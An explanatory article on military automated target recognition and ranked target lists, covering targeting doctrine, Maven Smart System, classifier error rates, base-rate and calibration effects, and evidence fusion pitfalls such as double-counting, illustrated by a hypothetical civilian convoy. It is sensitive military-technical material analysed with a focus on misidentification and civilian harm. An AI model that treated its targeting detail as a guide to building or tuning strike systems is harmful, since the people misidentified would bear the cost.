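# Automated target recognition and ranked target lists: how classification and weighting errors mislead operators

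## What target recognition and target lists are

Automated target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as "truck" or "launcher". Militaries combine its output with intercepted signals, location records and human reports to produce a target list, which ranks nominated targets by priority. In a hypothetical case, an operator in a headquarters opens a list of forty entries. The first entry is a column of nine vehicles on a road out of a town, labelled "military convoy", with a score well above that of a rocket battery in fourth place. The battery is real, but the column consists of families leaving the town in trucks and minibuses. The operator has a few minutes for each entry and sees nothing wrong on the screen.

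### From a detection to an approved attack

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine for targeting, defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force is considering for engagement or other action. NATO's *AJP-3.9* defines a target more broadly, as any area, structure, object, person or group that a force might want to affect by lethal or non-lethal means, and the United States has entered a formal reservation against that wording. Under the US definition, the families in the trucks are not a target because they perform no function for the adversary, so they could be treated as one only if a person or software misidentified them.

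Soldiers commonly break an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* explains each one. Finding means detecting an enemy object with reconnaissance sensors. Fixing means establishing its exact coordinates and confirming its status. Tracking means following its movement. Targeting, confusingly, means choosing a means of attack. Engaging means using the weapon, and assessing means checking what the strike did and whether to repeat it.

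For the convoy, the fix step matters most. In a national reservation published with NATO's doctrine (NATO, 2016), Italy places positive identification in this step when forces act at short notice. If the operator confirms the wrong identity then, the later steps can still go perfectly, and the drone will follow the trucks accurately and the assessment will record nine destroyed vehicles.

The find-to-assess steps are part of the longer US joint targeting cycle. Its six phases cover the commander's objectives, target development, matching weapons to targets, the decision, the mission and the assessment. In deliberate targeting, targets that staff know about in advance go through the whole cycle. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up too late for the plan, usually within the current 24 hours, and forces use the find-to-assess steps for these. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the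 same general rigour in both, but accept that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail before they strike it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns against equating "dynamic" with "mobile", since planners can schedule attacks on many moving targets, though not on nine vehicles that nobody expected.

Several decisions separate detecting an object from attacking it, and a single screen can easily make them look like one. Recognising an object establishes only what it is. Nominating it as a target adds the claim that acting against it would serve the commander's aims, and in US practice staff then open an electronic folder to hold the evidence. Vetting, which may come next, checks that the intelligence behind the nomination is accurate. The 2018 doctrine makes vetting optional because the intelligence agencies lack the capacity to check everything.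 Commanders ask for it where the risk of mischaracterisation is high or where a site may have both civil and military uses. Validation, normally done in front of a board, then checks that the target is lawful and serves the commander's aims. The air, land and sea components choose only from validated targets when they pick the ones they want struck in a given period. Staff merge these choices into a draft priority list, which the joint force commander approves.

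The draft list may hold more targets than the available forces can attack. Staff then draw a cut line across it to mark how far down they estimate the aircraft and munitions will reach. Urgent targets and changing priorities can override the line, but forces are still likely to strike targets near the top and usually don't strike those near the bottom that day.

Priority in this scheme measures a target's value. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, a potential target is important only to the extent that it enables enemy capabilities the commander needs to affect. This is separate from confidence in the object's identity, so an operator who takes a top ranking as a sign of confident identification may be misreading the list.

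Alongside the target lists, staff keep a no-strike list of objects and entities protected by international law or the rules of engagement, such as hospitals, schools, religious and cultural sites, and the embassies of countries outside the conflict. Under US doctrine this is not a target list, because nothing on it is a target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015) sets out separate procedures for nominating, verifying and approving entries and for changing their status. Some entries are there for policy reasons, so an attack on a listed site does not automatically break the law, as another of the reservations to the NATO doctrine points out. For the convoy, it matters more that absence from the list is not evidence that the vehicles are military. The list can only hold what somebody has already identified, and nobody will have entered nine vehicles that set off an hour ago.

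### Recognition, decision support and autonomous weapons

ATR assigns a label to an object. A decision support system goes further by proposing or ranking options, but a person still makes the decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s, when developers wrote their decision trees by hand, and describes a recent shift to models that learn patterns from data. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and engages targets without human input at the time. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar boundary. It limits the term "decision support" to cases where a human uses the system to make a decision, and so excludes missile guidance and the control of drone swarms.

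The same sort of image classifier can be used in all three. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile, for example, has a recognition algorithm that can lock on to fixed targets without the operator. Its makers trained it on more than 800,000 frames, which Wood and colleagues calculate would be less than ten hours of film. They think the worries about weapons with such limited autonomy are mostly about reliability. Decision support has the same problem, and people using it may also hand over a life-and-death judgement without quite noticing. Wood and colleagues also observe that a system for processing intelligence and a system for nominating targets can make the same mistake with different consequences. If a classifier wrongly labels some trucks a "military convoy", the result in an analyst's archive is a bad record, but at the head of a target list the label may lead to the deaths of the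 people in the trucks.

### Maven Smart System

Much of what is publicly known about such platforms concerns Maven Smart System (MSS), which the software company Palantir builds for the US military to display intelligence combined from different sources and support targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the system using official demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

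The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir soon took its place. The software began as an aid to intelligence analysis and later spread to targeting, logistics and disaster relief (U.S. Army War College, 2026). "Maven" is still the name of the wider programme, which includes ATR. MSS is the platform, and it combines detections from Maven's ATR with many other feeds. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

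In outline, a computer-vision model finds a possible target in satellite or drone video and puts a yellow box around it, and an analyst reviews and validates the label. A user can then select the detection, compare nearby aircraft and other assets by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the attack and watch the result, all in the same system. CSIS describes an algorithm that ranks these assets for a given strike, but does not make clear how far software, rather than staff, ranks the targets themselves. Analysts can now also use large language models to query the data in plain language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude has been used for this, though in 2026 the Pentagon moved to make its vendors remove the model after a contract dispute.

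James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of MSS users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. So at least half of the September users had been using it for less than nine months. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, including the reserves.

The war in Iran accounts for much of this demand. The United States used MSS to help strike more than 1,000 targets there in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase on what was possible before. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports an official count of more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours, and Harper quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, on 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. None of these official tallies of targets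 struck includes a count of how many were misidentified.

Other countries have comparable programmes. Israel uses a system named Gospel to propose buildings and other structures as targets, and one named Lavender to score people. Britain's Asgard programme is buying software for the "decide" part of targeting, and the government named 26 contractors for the programme in January 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. Ukraine runs a recognition platform, Avengers, inside its DELTA combat system. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says Avengers identifies 70% of enemy equipment, but that figure doesn't include how many civilian vehicles it marks as military.

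### Why armed forces want such systems

Armies collect far more imagery than they can look at. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded video around the clock, and some of it was never watched. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery, according to CSIS. The Pentagon's sensors collect much more than Maxar's.

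A second complaint was that drone video, radar, intercepts and documents arrived in incompatible formats. Analysts sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, estimated that his people spent 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. Stanley counted eight or nine separate systems needed to move from an identified target to a strike.

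MSS can also reduce the staff needed for targeting. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, a series in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed MSS, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. Probasco interviewed members of the corps and watched one of the exercises. However, the units fired at practice targets, and the brief reports efficiency but no error rate for either cell. CSIS goes further and says that MSS can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but it provides no measurement of accuracy to support this.

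Army leaders now aim for 1,000 decisions an hour, where a decision may be to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people shared the decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

The argument for automation is about errors as well as speed. Probasco notes that the manual process had errors too, at every point where someone collected data, sought permission or matched a munition to a target. A platform that shows civilian populations on the same map as the enemy might well save the convoy, if the data are right and someone looks at the map. Critics doubt that anyone will have time to look. Chris Cole of the campaign group Drone Wars UK told Computer Weekly that faster targeting erodes human oversight and will inevitably mean more civilian casualties. The same article cites the American strike on a girls' school in Iran, though nobody has confirmed that software selected the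 school.

### Wrong class and wrong weight

The nine vehicles can reach the top of the list by two routes. One is misclassification, the assignment of an object, person or site to the wrong class. The vision model may mistake a minibus for an armoured carrier, or a trailer for a launcher. The error can also come a step later, after the model has identified the object correctly. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes a target's physical characteristics, which sensors can detect, from its functional ones, which describe what it does and usually have to be inferred. A truck carrying shells looks much the same as one carrying a family. A vehicle can therefore be correctly identified as a truck but wrongly classed as military, which is still a false positive, a civilian object marked as military.

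The other route is a weighting error, a mistake in how much each feature counts towards a target's score. Suppose the system has labelled every vehicle correctly, none of them as military. It has also correctly recorded that they are travelling close together, that an enemy unit used the same road last week, and that a phone in one of them once called a number of interest. If the scoring rule gives too much weight to the road and the phone, the families will still rank above the rocket battery. An analyst who goes back to the video will find nothing to correct, because the labels are right and the fault is in the scoring rule, which the operator may never see.

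Classification and weighting errors can combine. If a scoring rule gives the class "launcher" a very large weight, mislabeling one trailer can move its whole column to first place on the target list. With a smaller weight, the same mistake might have left the column thirty-fifth, below the cut line.

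## How a system recognises an object, and how often it is wrong

Recognition software has to find and label the nine vehicles before a scoring rule can rank them. It searches an image for regions that might contain an object, assigns each region to a class and gives the assignment a score, which operators usually read as the system's confidence. An analyst sees the detection only if its score is above a threshold that someone chose in advance. Published error rates for the labelling step alone range from 0.05% to about 98%, depending mainly on how closely the test images resembled the training images.

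### From an image to a label

Software reads a frame of drone video as a grid of numbers that record brightness and colour. A common way of searching such grids comes from a system that Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, proposed for radar images in 1993. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its three stages. Pre-screening quickly discards ground that obviously contains no target. Discrimination examines the remaining regions more closely to separate real targets from natural clutter. Classification then identifies each target, sometimes down to the model. The survey uses "detection" for all the steps that lead to locating an object, and "classification" for naming it.

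A detection error occurs when the software misses a vehicle or draws a box around something that isn't one. The minibuses in the convoy are vehicles, so boxes around them are correct. If the software labels a minibus "armoured carrier", it has made a classification error.

Most current classifiers are neural networks. Developers train a network by feeding it labelled images and adjusting its internal values until its outputs match the labels. For a new image, the network calculates one number for each class on its list. Softmax, a standard function, converts these numbers into positive shares that add up to 100%. The class with the largest share becomes the label, and its share usually serves as the confidence score. In an invented example, a minibus gets 72% for "armoured carrier", 20% for "truck" and 8% for "launcher". The analyst sees the minibus labelled as an armoured carrier if the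 confidence threshold is 70%, but sees no military detection if it is 80%.

A lower detection threshold finds more of the real targets but lets through more false alarms, and analysts soon tire of those. Katrina Manson, a journalist interviewed in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), describes Project Maven's first deployment, in Somalia. The algorithms processed each video frame separately, so detections flickered on and off from one frame to the next. They were also "picking up everything", and the analysts quickly stopped using them. The Maven team then sent a specialist to work alongside the analysts and fine-tune how they used the software. Later, during a live operation, the software detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human had spotted.

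### Why radar images are harder to interpret

Cloud and darkness limit ordinary cameras, so armed forces also use synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which works day and night in nearly all weather. An aircraft or satellite sends out microwave pulses as it moves and combines the echoes from many positions, which gives a much sharper image than its antenna could produce from one position. The image shows how strongly each surface reflected microwaves back to the sensor, which may have little to do with how the surface looks to the eye. A truck can appear as a cluster of bright points where metal edges and corners returned the pulse.

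Zhou and colleagues list several effects that make such images hard for people and software to interpret. Echoes interfere with one another and cover the image in grainy speckle. Radar places objects by their distance from the sensor, so the echo from a treetop can arrive before the echo from the trunk and appear on top of a vehicle parked in front of the tree. Researchers call this layover. Tall objects also cast radar shadows that hide whatever is behind them. A small change in viewing angle may alter which points on a vehicle are brightest, so the same truck can look quite different on two passes. The specialists who label training images struggle with the same effects, and some of their mistakes end up in the training data.

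The convoy is also moving, and movement can blur a vehicle in a SAR image. The survey covers only static images and leaves moving targets to separate reviews, so its accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well a system would recognise nine vehicles moving along a road.

Many of those accuracy figures come from MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, released in the 1990s. Accuracy on its standard test rose from 90% with a method from 2001 to 99.95% with one from 2025. Zhou and colleagues warn that such scores often reflect tuning to the dataset rather than practical performance.

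### Accuracy, precision and the base rate

Even a correctly measured accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose a system examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are rocket launchers and the rest are civilian. (These numbers and those in the worked examples below are invented.) The system flags 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 vehicles. That gives 90 correct flags and 495 false alarms, so only about 15% of the 585 flagged vehicles are launchers.

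Recall is the share of real launchers that the system flags, here 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of the other vehicles that it flags, here 5%. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, here 15%. Accuracy is the share of all 10,000 vehicles that it correctly flags or correctly leaves unflagged, here about 95%. A system that never flagged anything would miss every launcher and still be 99% accurate.

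An operator looking at a flagged vehicle needs to know the precision. A manufacturer can't supply that number once and for all, because it also depends on the base rate, the share of all observed objects that really are military. If r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and b is the base rate, then

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

The table keeps recall at 90% and the false-positive rate at 5%, and changes only the number of launchers.

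| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Base rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |

When the same software labels a vehicle a launcher, it could be right 19 times out of 20 at a rocket depot but less than once in 50 on a busy civilian road. A test set with equal numbers of launchers and trucks will give a much higher precision than the software would have on that road.

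At a base rate of 1%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half the flags to be correct, and to 0.1% for nine in ten to be correct. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the system then misses more launchers. If a higher threshold reduced recall to 70% and the false-positive rate to 1%, the system would produce 70 correct flags and 99 false alarms. Precision would rise to 41%, but the system would miss 30 launchers instead of 10, which a commander whose troops are under rocket fire may not accept.

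The more civilian vehicles travel together, the more likely the software is to wrongly flag at least one of them. If it wrongly flags 5% of civilian vehicles and its errors are independent, it has a 37% chance of flagging at least one vehicle in a civilian convoy of nine. The errors are probably not independent, because all nine vehicles share the same road, light and camera angle. In that case, most convoys would get no false flags and a few would get several. An operator might take several matching labels as confirmation, even though they have a single cause.

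Confusion between these measures may explain an apparent conflict between reports of Maven's early performance. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy after a week of combat trials. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, writes that Maven's detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. Both can be true, even without any differences between the two deployments. If more than half the detections were wrong, precision was below 50%. A system with such low precision can still have high accuracy, as the launcher example shows.

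### When 90% confidence is wrong

Operators rarely see a precision figure, but many see a confidence score and treat it as one. Calibration is how closely a system's confidence scores match how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, about nine in ten detections scored at 90% are correct.

In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, while its own confidence rating was 90%. Military Times takes these figures from remarks to Defense One by Daniel Simpson, then a major general in Air Force intelligence. Simpson called the system "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

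A system can also lose its calibration when the proportion of targets changes, even if the software and the appearance of the vehicles stay the same. Suppose developers calibrated it on a test set in which half the vehicles were launchers, so that a score of 90% meant odds of 9 to 1 that a vehicle was a launcher. The army then uses it in an area where 1 vehicle in 100 is a launcher. Before anyone looks at an image, the odds are now 1 to 99 instead of even. The same score now corresponds to odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%, but the screen still shows 90%. Developers can correct for this if they know the local base rate, but in a war they may have only a rough guess.

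### Why the software picks the wrong class

One common cause is that the network has learned the background along with the vehicle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the centre of every MSTAR image, which removed the vehicle and left only a narrow frame of ground. A network trained and tested on these frames still identified the missing vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, because the ground differed between vehicle types. Part of a 99% score on MSTAR may therefore come from recognising the ground.

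This shortcut fails in new terrain. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a larger radar dataset of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain. When the training and test images came from similar conditions, the best of the ten classification methods they tested was 96.4% accurate. They then trained the methods on images from open sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on images from a city, a factory area and woodland. Accuracy fell to between 12.9% and 33.6%, and one method was only 2% accurate in woodland.

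Shaya ran the same test of new terrain with one network, and its accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. Blanking out everything except the vehicle raised accuracy only to 30.8%, so the background explains only part of the fall. Pretraining on radar images didn't solve the problem either. SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images, relied on the background more heavily than a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. Shaya's paper is a single-author preprint, though its main result falls within the range that Liu and colleagues reported.

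These tests are stricter than the convoy's case in one respect, because the system must identify the exact type out of 40. Confusing two makes of car would do no harm on a target list, where the errors that matter are those that confuse civilian and military vehicles. Liu and colleagues also ran a test that combined their 40 civilian types with MSTAR's ten military ones, and the best method scored 85.2% overall. That score doesn't show how many of the errors labelled a civilian vehicle as military.

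Viewing angle affects accuracy about as much as terrain does. Shaya varied the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar looks down, and kept the amount of training data fixed. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. The direction the vehicle faces matters too. Liu and colleagues trained their methods on images covering one-sixth of the possible headings, and the best method was right only 29% of the time on the remaining headings. A drone that flies higher than usual, or a convoy that turns a corner, could create the same kind of mismatch with the training images.

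Objects are also harder to recognise when they are partly hidden. In the ATRNet-STAR images, the shadows of buildings and roadside trees hide parts of some vehicles, and nearby trees in woodland add echoes that don't come from the vehicle. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. Systems can also confuse similar shapes in a clear view. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that in Ukraine, Maven's algorithms at first couldn't tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, so they couldn't help assess whether a strike had worked.

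The most dangerous case for the convoy may be an object whose class the developers never included. Softmax shares always add up to 100%, so a network without an "unknown" option has to give some known class the largest share. A network trained only on MSTAR's ten military vehicles would label every minibus as one of those ten. A high threshold may not catch such cases because, as Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Known Meets Unknown*, models often give unjustifiably high confidence to an unknown object that resembles a known class. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) makes the related point that high confidence doesn't imply enough evidence for the class the model has named.

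Gaps in the training data can cause misidentification even when the data includes every class. Shaya trained a network on 30 vehicle types from two depression angles and on 10 types from only one of them, then tested those 10 at the angle they lacked. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the network identified about 9% of these images correctly and labelled 89.5% as one of the other 30 types. Accuracy had been 22.4% when no type had training images at the test angle, so adding images for most types made recognition of the rest worse. The network had apparently learned to label anything seen from the new angle as one of the 30 types it had been trained on at that angle. Shaya calls this a confident misidentification, although the experiment counted labels and did not measure confidence scores.

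By the same logic, an army that collected many new images of enemy launchers and none of local minibuses might increase its false alarms. Researchers in open-set recognition are working on classifiers that can reject objects outside their known classes. Shaya also suggests a simpler safeguard that doesn't require a better network. The system knows the angle of each image, so it can compare that angle with the nearest training image for each candidate class and refer the case to an analyst when the gap is large. Terrain is harder to check this way because the difference between a desert and a wood can't be measured in degrees.

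### The published figures for Maven

In tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. These are probably the best-known error figures for a military recognition system in use. They come from a 2024 Bloomberg report, and later articles repeat them second-hand. Military Times attributes Bloomberg's figures to Pentagon data and adds that Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. Its coverage of the 2026 war in Iran still gave the 60% in the present tense, when the figure was about two years old. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg report, notes that the training data emphasised deserts and that the success rate dropped in other environments. Neither account states how many images the test used, which objects they showed or how long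 the analysts had to look at them.

A score for objects "correctly identified" sounds most like recall. If so, it leaves out false alarms, and including them could change whether the software or the analysts rank higher. In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles with 100 launchers, if the software had a false-positive rate of 1% and 60% recall, it would produce 60 correct flags and 99 false alarms, a precision of 38%. If the analysts had a false-positive rate of 5% and 84% recall, they would produce 84 correct flags and 495 false alarms, a precision of about 15%. The true false-positive rates may well be the other way round. Without them, the comparison can't show which is more likely to mark a civilian convoy as military.

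According to Manson, the Maven team found it hard to say whether algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. Its members also thought the comparison unfair, since software could search far more ground than any person and pass on what it found for someone to check. Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026) similarly says that algorithms can exceed people in scale "but not necessarily in accuracy". Analysts who look only at flagged objects can remove false alarms but can't recover what the software missed, so if the detector has 60% recall, the team's recall can't exceed 60%.

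The figures are best treated as history, because Maven's accuracy has risen and fallen sharply. Algorithms that had become good enough in the desert scored 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. Early in the war in Ukraine, detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%. The algorithms couldn't recognise objects in snow. According to Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, the Americans gathered more satellite images, including some of the long line of Russian tanks on the way to Kyiv, and pressed their suppliers to retrain the algorithms overnight. Scores began to recover, though Manson doesn't give the level they reached.

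CSIS writes that by all accounts the performance of Maven Smart System has "improved dramatically" since the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024. The claim follows a comparison with the much larger targeting cell of 2003, so it seems to be about staffing and speed rather than recognition accuracy. The system may well recognise objects better than it did in 2024, but this claim isn't evidence of that.

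Manson reported in 2026 that the Pentagon had begun a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels. The resulting algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, and officials demonstrated this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But she also says that accuracy at sea is still lower than anyone would want, and that target recognition on board drones "has not been successful". On a vessel with a single camera, a drop of spray can disturb the tracking.

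Retraining helped in Ukraine, but it took time. Manson considers it mission-critical that algorithms suit the terrain and the enemy's weapons in the opening days of a war, when developers have had the least chance to adapt them.

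## How signals and location data are combined into one identification

Even a correct label doesn't show whether a minibus is carrying a family or a squad of soldiers. To find out, militaries add intercepted calls, phone locations and older records. Fusion combines this evidence into one judgement about one object. It can correct a mistaken label if the sources are separate, but it can make one weak report look almost certain if they aren't. The operator may see the same high confidence figure in both cases.

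### What signals and images contribute

Signals intelligence comes from communications and other electronic emissions. CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’*, a commentary by academics, includes intercepted phone calls, text messages and mass surveillance of the internet in this category. An intercept can show who contacted whom, what they said and roughly where the phone was, but not which vehicle the phone was in.

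Geospatial intelligence comes from satellite pictures, drone video and maps. It can show nine vehicles, the distance between them and the road they are on, but not who is inside or whom they have called. Signals and geospatial intelligence each seem to fill the gap in the other, so commanders want both on one screen. This apparent fit can also make a mistaken match between a phone and a vehicle convincing.

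### From separate reports to one identity

The software first has to align the reports in time and place. Suppose a receiver locates a phone at 09:00 and a drone films the same road at 09:02. (All the convoy numbers in this section are invented.) Vehicles travelling at 36 kilometres an hour cover 1.2 kilometres in two minutes. If the software ignores the delay, it will look for the phone in whatever vehicle has since reached the phone's 09:00 position.

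The system then has to decide which reports concern the same object, a step called data association. A typical method predicts where each known vehicle should be at the time of the new report and compares the prediction with the reported position. The simplest rule picks the nearest vehicle. More careful methods keep several possible matches and give each a probability. The choice of method matters far more on a crowded road out of a town than for a single truck in a desert.

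Once it has matched the reports, the software combines them to calculate how strongly they favour one explanation over another. It then assigns an identity, such as "military convoy", a particular unit or a named person. With a phone, the name may come from a registration record, in which case the identification is correct only if the registered owner is carrying the phone. A mistake at any earlier step carries through to the identity, so the software can identify the wrong vehicle even if it combines the evidence correctly.

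### Combining evidence with Bayes' rule

The standard method for combining evidence is Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written with odds:

odds after a report = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often such a report would appear for a military vehicle than for a civilian one. For a source with 90% recall and 5% false positives, as in the earlier launcher example, the ratio is 90 divided by 5, or 18. At a base rate of 1%, the odds before any report are 1 to 99. One report raises them to 18 to 99, or about 15%, the same result as in that example. A second, independent report with the same ratio raises them to 324 to 99, or about 77%.

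Two sources are independent only if a civilian vehicle misidentified using the first is no more likely than any other civilian vehicle to be misidentified using the second. An intercept and a radar image might meet this condition, but two images from the same drone probably wouldn't, since they share a camera angle.

### One report counted twice

If the second report merely repeats the first, it would have appeared whether the vehicle was military or not. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, so the probability that the vehicle is military should stay at about 15%, but software that treats the report as new evidence will show 77%.

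One intercept can be counted three times without anyone being careless. Suppose an intercept suggests that fighters are using the road. A drone analyst reads it and labels the column "probable military". An allied headquarters then sends back a summary of both. The database now holds three entries from three organisations, all based on the same intercept. If the software multiplies the odds by 18 for each entry, it will show 98%.

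Partial copying between sources does more damage than one might expect. In the table below, the second source sometimes repeats the first source's result and otherwise produces an independent result with the same error rates.

| How often the second source copies the first | Likelihood ratio of the second report | Probability that the vehicle is military |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 18 | 77% |
| 1 time in 10 | 6.3 | 53% |
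| Half the time | 1.8 | 25% |
| Always | 1 | 15% |

If the second analyst copies the first just one time in ten, the probability falls from 77% to 53%. A fusion system would need that copying rate to calculate the probability correctly, and probably nobody has recorded it.

Engineers call the problem "data incest" or "rumour propagation". *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) defines data incest as double-counting one participant's information because the others don't know how it reached them, which makes them overconfident. *State Estimation* (2026) shows that when two estimators pass a single estimate back and forth and treat each return as new data, their stated uncertainty shrinks towards zero, although neither has learned anything. Suppose a phone's position has a stated error of 100 metres, and each exchange halves the variance, which is the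 square of that error. After ten exchanges, with no second measurement, the stated error would be about 3 metres, precise enough to pick out one minibus in the convoy.

To avoid double counting, the information two estimates share can be removed before they are combined. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) explains that doing this exactly requires tracking where every item came from through all earlier exchanges. This tracking usually takes a lot of computing, according to *Rumor-robust Decentralized Gaussian Process Learning, Fusion, and Planning* (2020), which proposes a way to combine predictions about several moving targets without double counting.

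Duplicated information cannot always be removed exactly. In an example from *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (2013), a participant receives two estimates that both draw on the same two earlier ones. The participant can subtract the duplicates if it has also received both originals, but not if one is missing. A headquarters has a similar problem when it receives two summaries of the same two reports but only one of the reports themselves. Its problem may be harder, because these papers deal with numerical estimates, and a paraphrase in an analyst's summary is much harder to trace.

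### Separating ignorance from disbelief

A probability of 50% can mean that strong evidence points both ways or that there is hardly any evidence at all. Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical framework for evidence, distinguishes these cases by letting a source assign weight to a set of possibilities as well as to a single one. The weights, called masses, add up to 1. Belief in "military" is the mass that specifically supports it, and its plausibility is all the mass that doesn't contradict it.

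Suppose an intercept assigns a mass of 0.6 to "military" and 0.4 to "military or civilian". Belief in "military" is then 0.6 and its plausibility is 1. Belief in "civilian" is 0, but its plausibility is 0.4, because the mass on "military or civilian" represents uncertainty and doesn't count against "civilian". A drone that sees only cloud would assign all its mass to "military or civilian".

Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying the masses they assign to sets of possible identities and giving each product to the identities the two sets share. If the sets share none, the rule discards the product and scales up the rest. This works badly when sources disagree sharply. Suppose video gives 0.99 to "launcher" and 0.01 to "bus", while signals give 0.99 to "ambulance" and 0.01 to "bus". The rule discards nearly all the mass and gives "bus" a mass of 1, even though each source gave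 it only 0.01. Ronald Yager's alternative rule transfers the conflicting mass to "could be anything", which avoids unwarranted certainty but gives an operator little to act on.

Neither rule detects copied evidence. If someone enters the 0.6 intercept twice, Dempster's rule raises belief in "military" to 84%.

### A test on simulated aircraft

In *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction*, Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj (2026) tried to keep the benefits of Dempster's rule while handling conflicting evidence better. India's Aeronautical Development Agency funded the work. The researchers had no public data, so they simulated 500 flight tracks for each of eight classes, including bombers, airliners, missiles, and military and civilian helicopters. They cut each 20-second track into one-second pieces and trained three classifiers on speed, acceleration,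 altitude, turn rate and radar reflection.

Individually, the three classifiers were correct 74%, 76% and 81% of the time. Combining all three with Dempster's rule gave 84% accuracy, and carrying the evidence forward from one second to the next gave 85%. But adding only one of the weaker classifiers to the best one left accuracy at 81%. All three were trained on the same simulated tracks, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between separate sensors would have been.

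The researchers' own rule reached 88%. When the classifiers disagree about two easily confused classes, it moves the conflicting mass to a combined answer such as "bomber or airliner". The number of misclassified one-second pieces of bomber tracks fell from 475 to 251. Part of this gain comes from the scoring, because an either/or answer counts as correct if it includes the true class. Such an answer is a useful warning to a pilot who can wait for more evidence, but it doesn't identify the aircraft.

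The test also leaves out the steps that would be hardest with a convoy. Bhutia and colleagues assume that the sensor data are already fused and aligned in time, and that there is only one target, so the software never has to match signals to objects. Their simulated airliners fly at 75 to 105 metres per second, less than half normal cruising speed. The results are reasonable evidence that combining classifiers can help, but give little indication of how often fusion would be right on a busy road.

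### A signal attached to the wrong vehicle

Suppose the receiver locates a phone of interest to within 300 metres, and six vehicles are inside that circle. Without other information, each has a one-in-six chance of carrying the phone. A system that picks the nearest vehicle and ignores the other five multiplies that vehicle's odds by the full 18, giving a probability of 15%. If the other five are civilian, a calculation that accounts for the uncertain match multiplies the odds by only about 3.8, giving a probability of about 4%.

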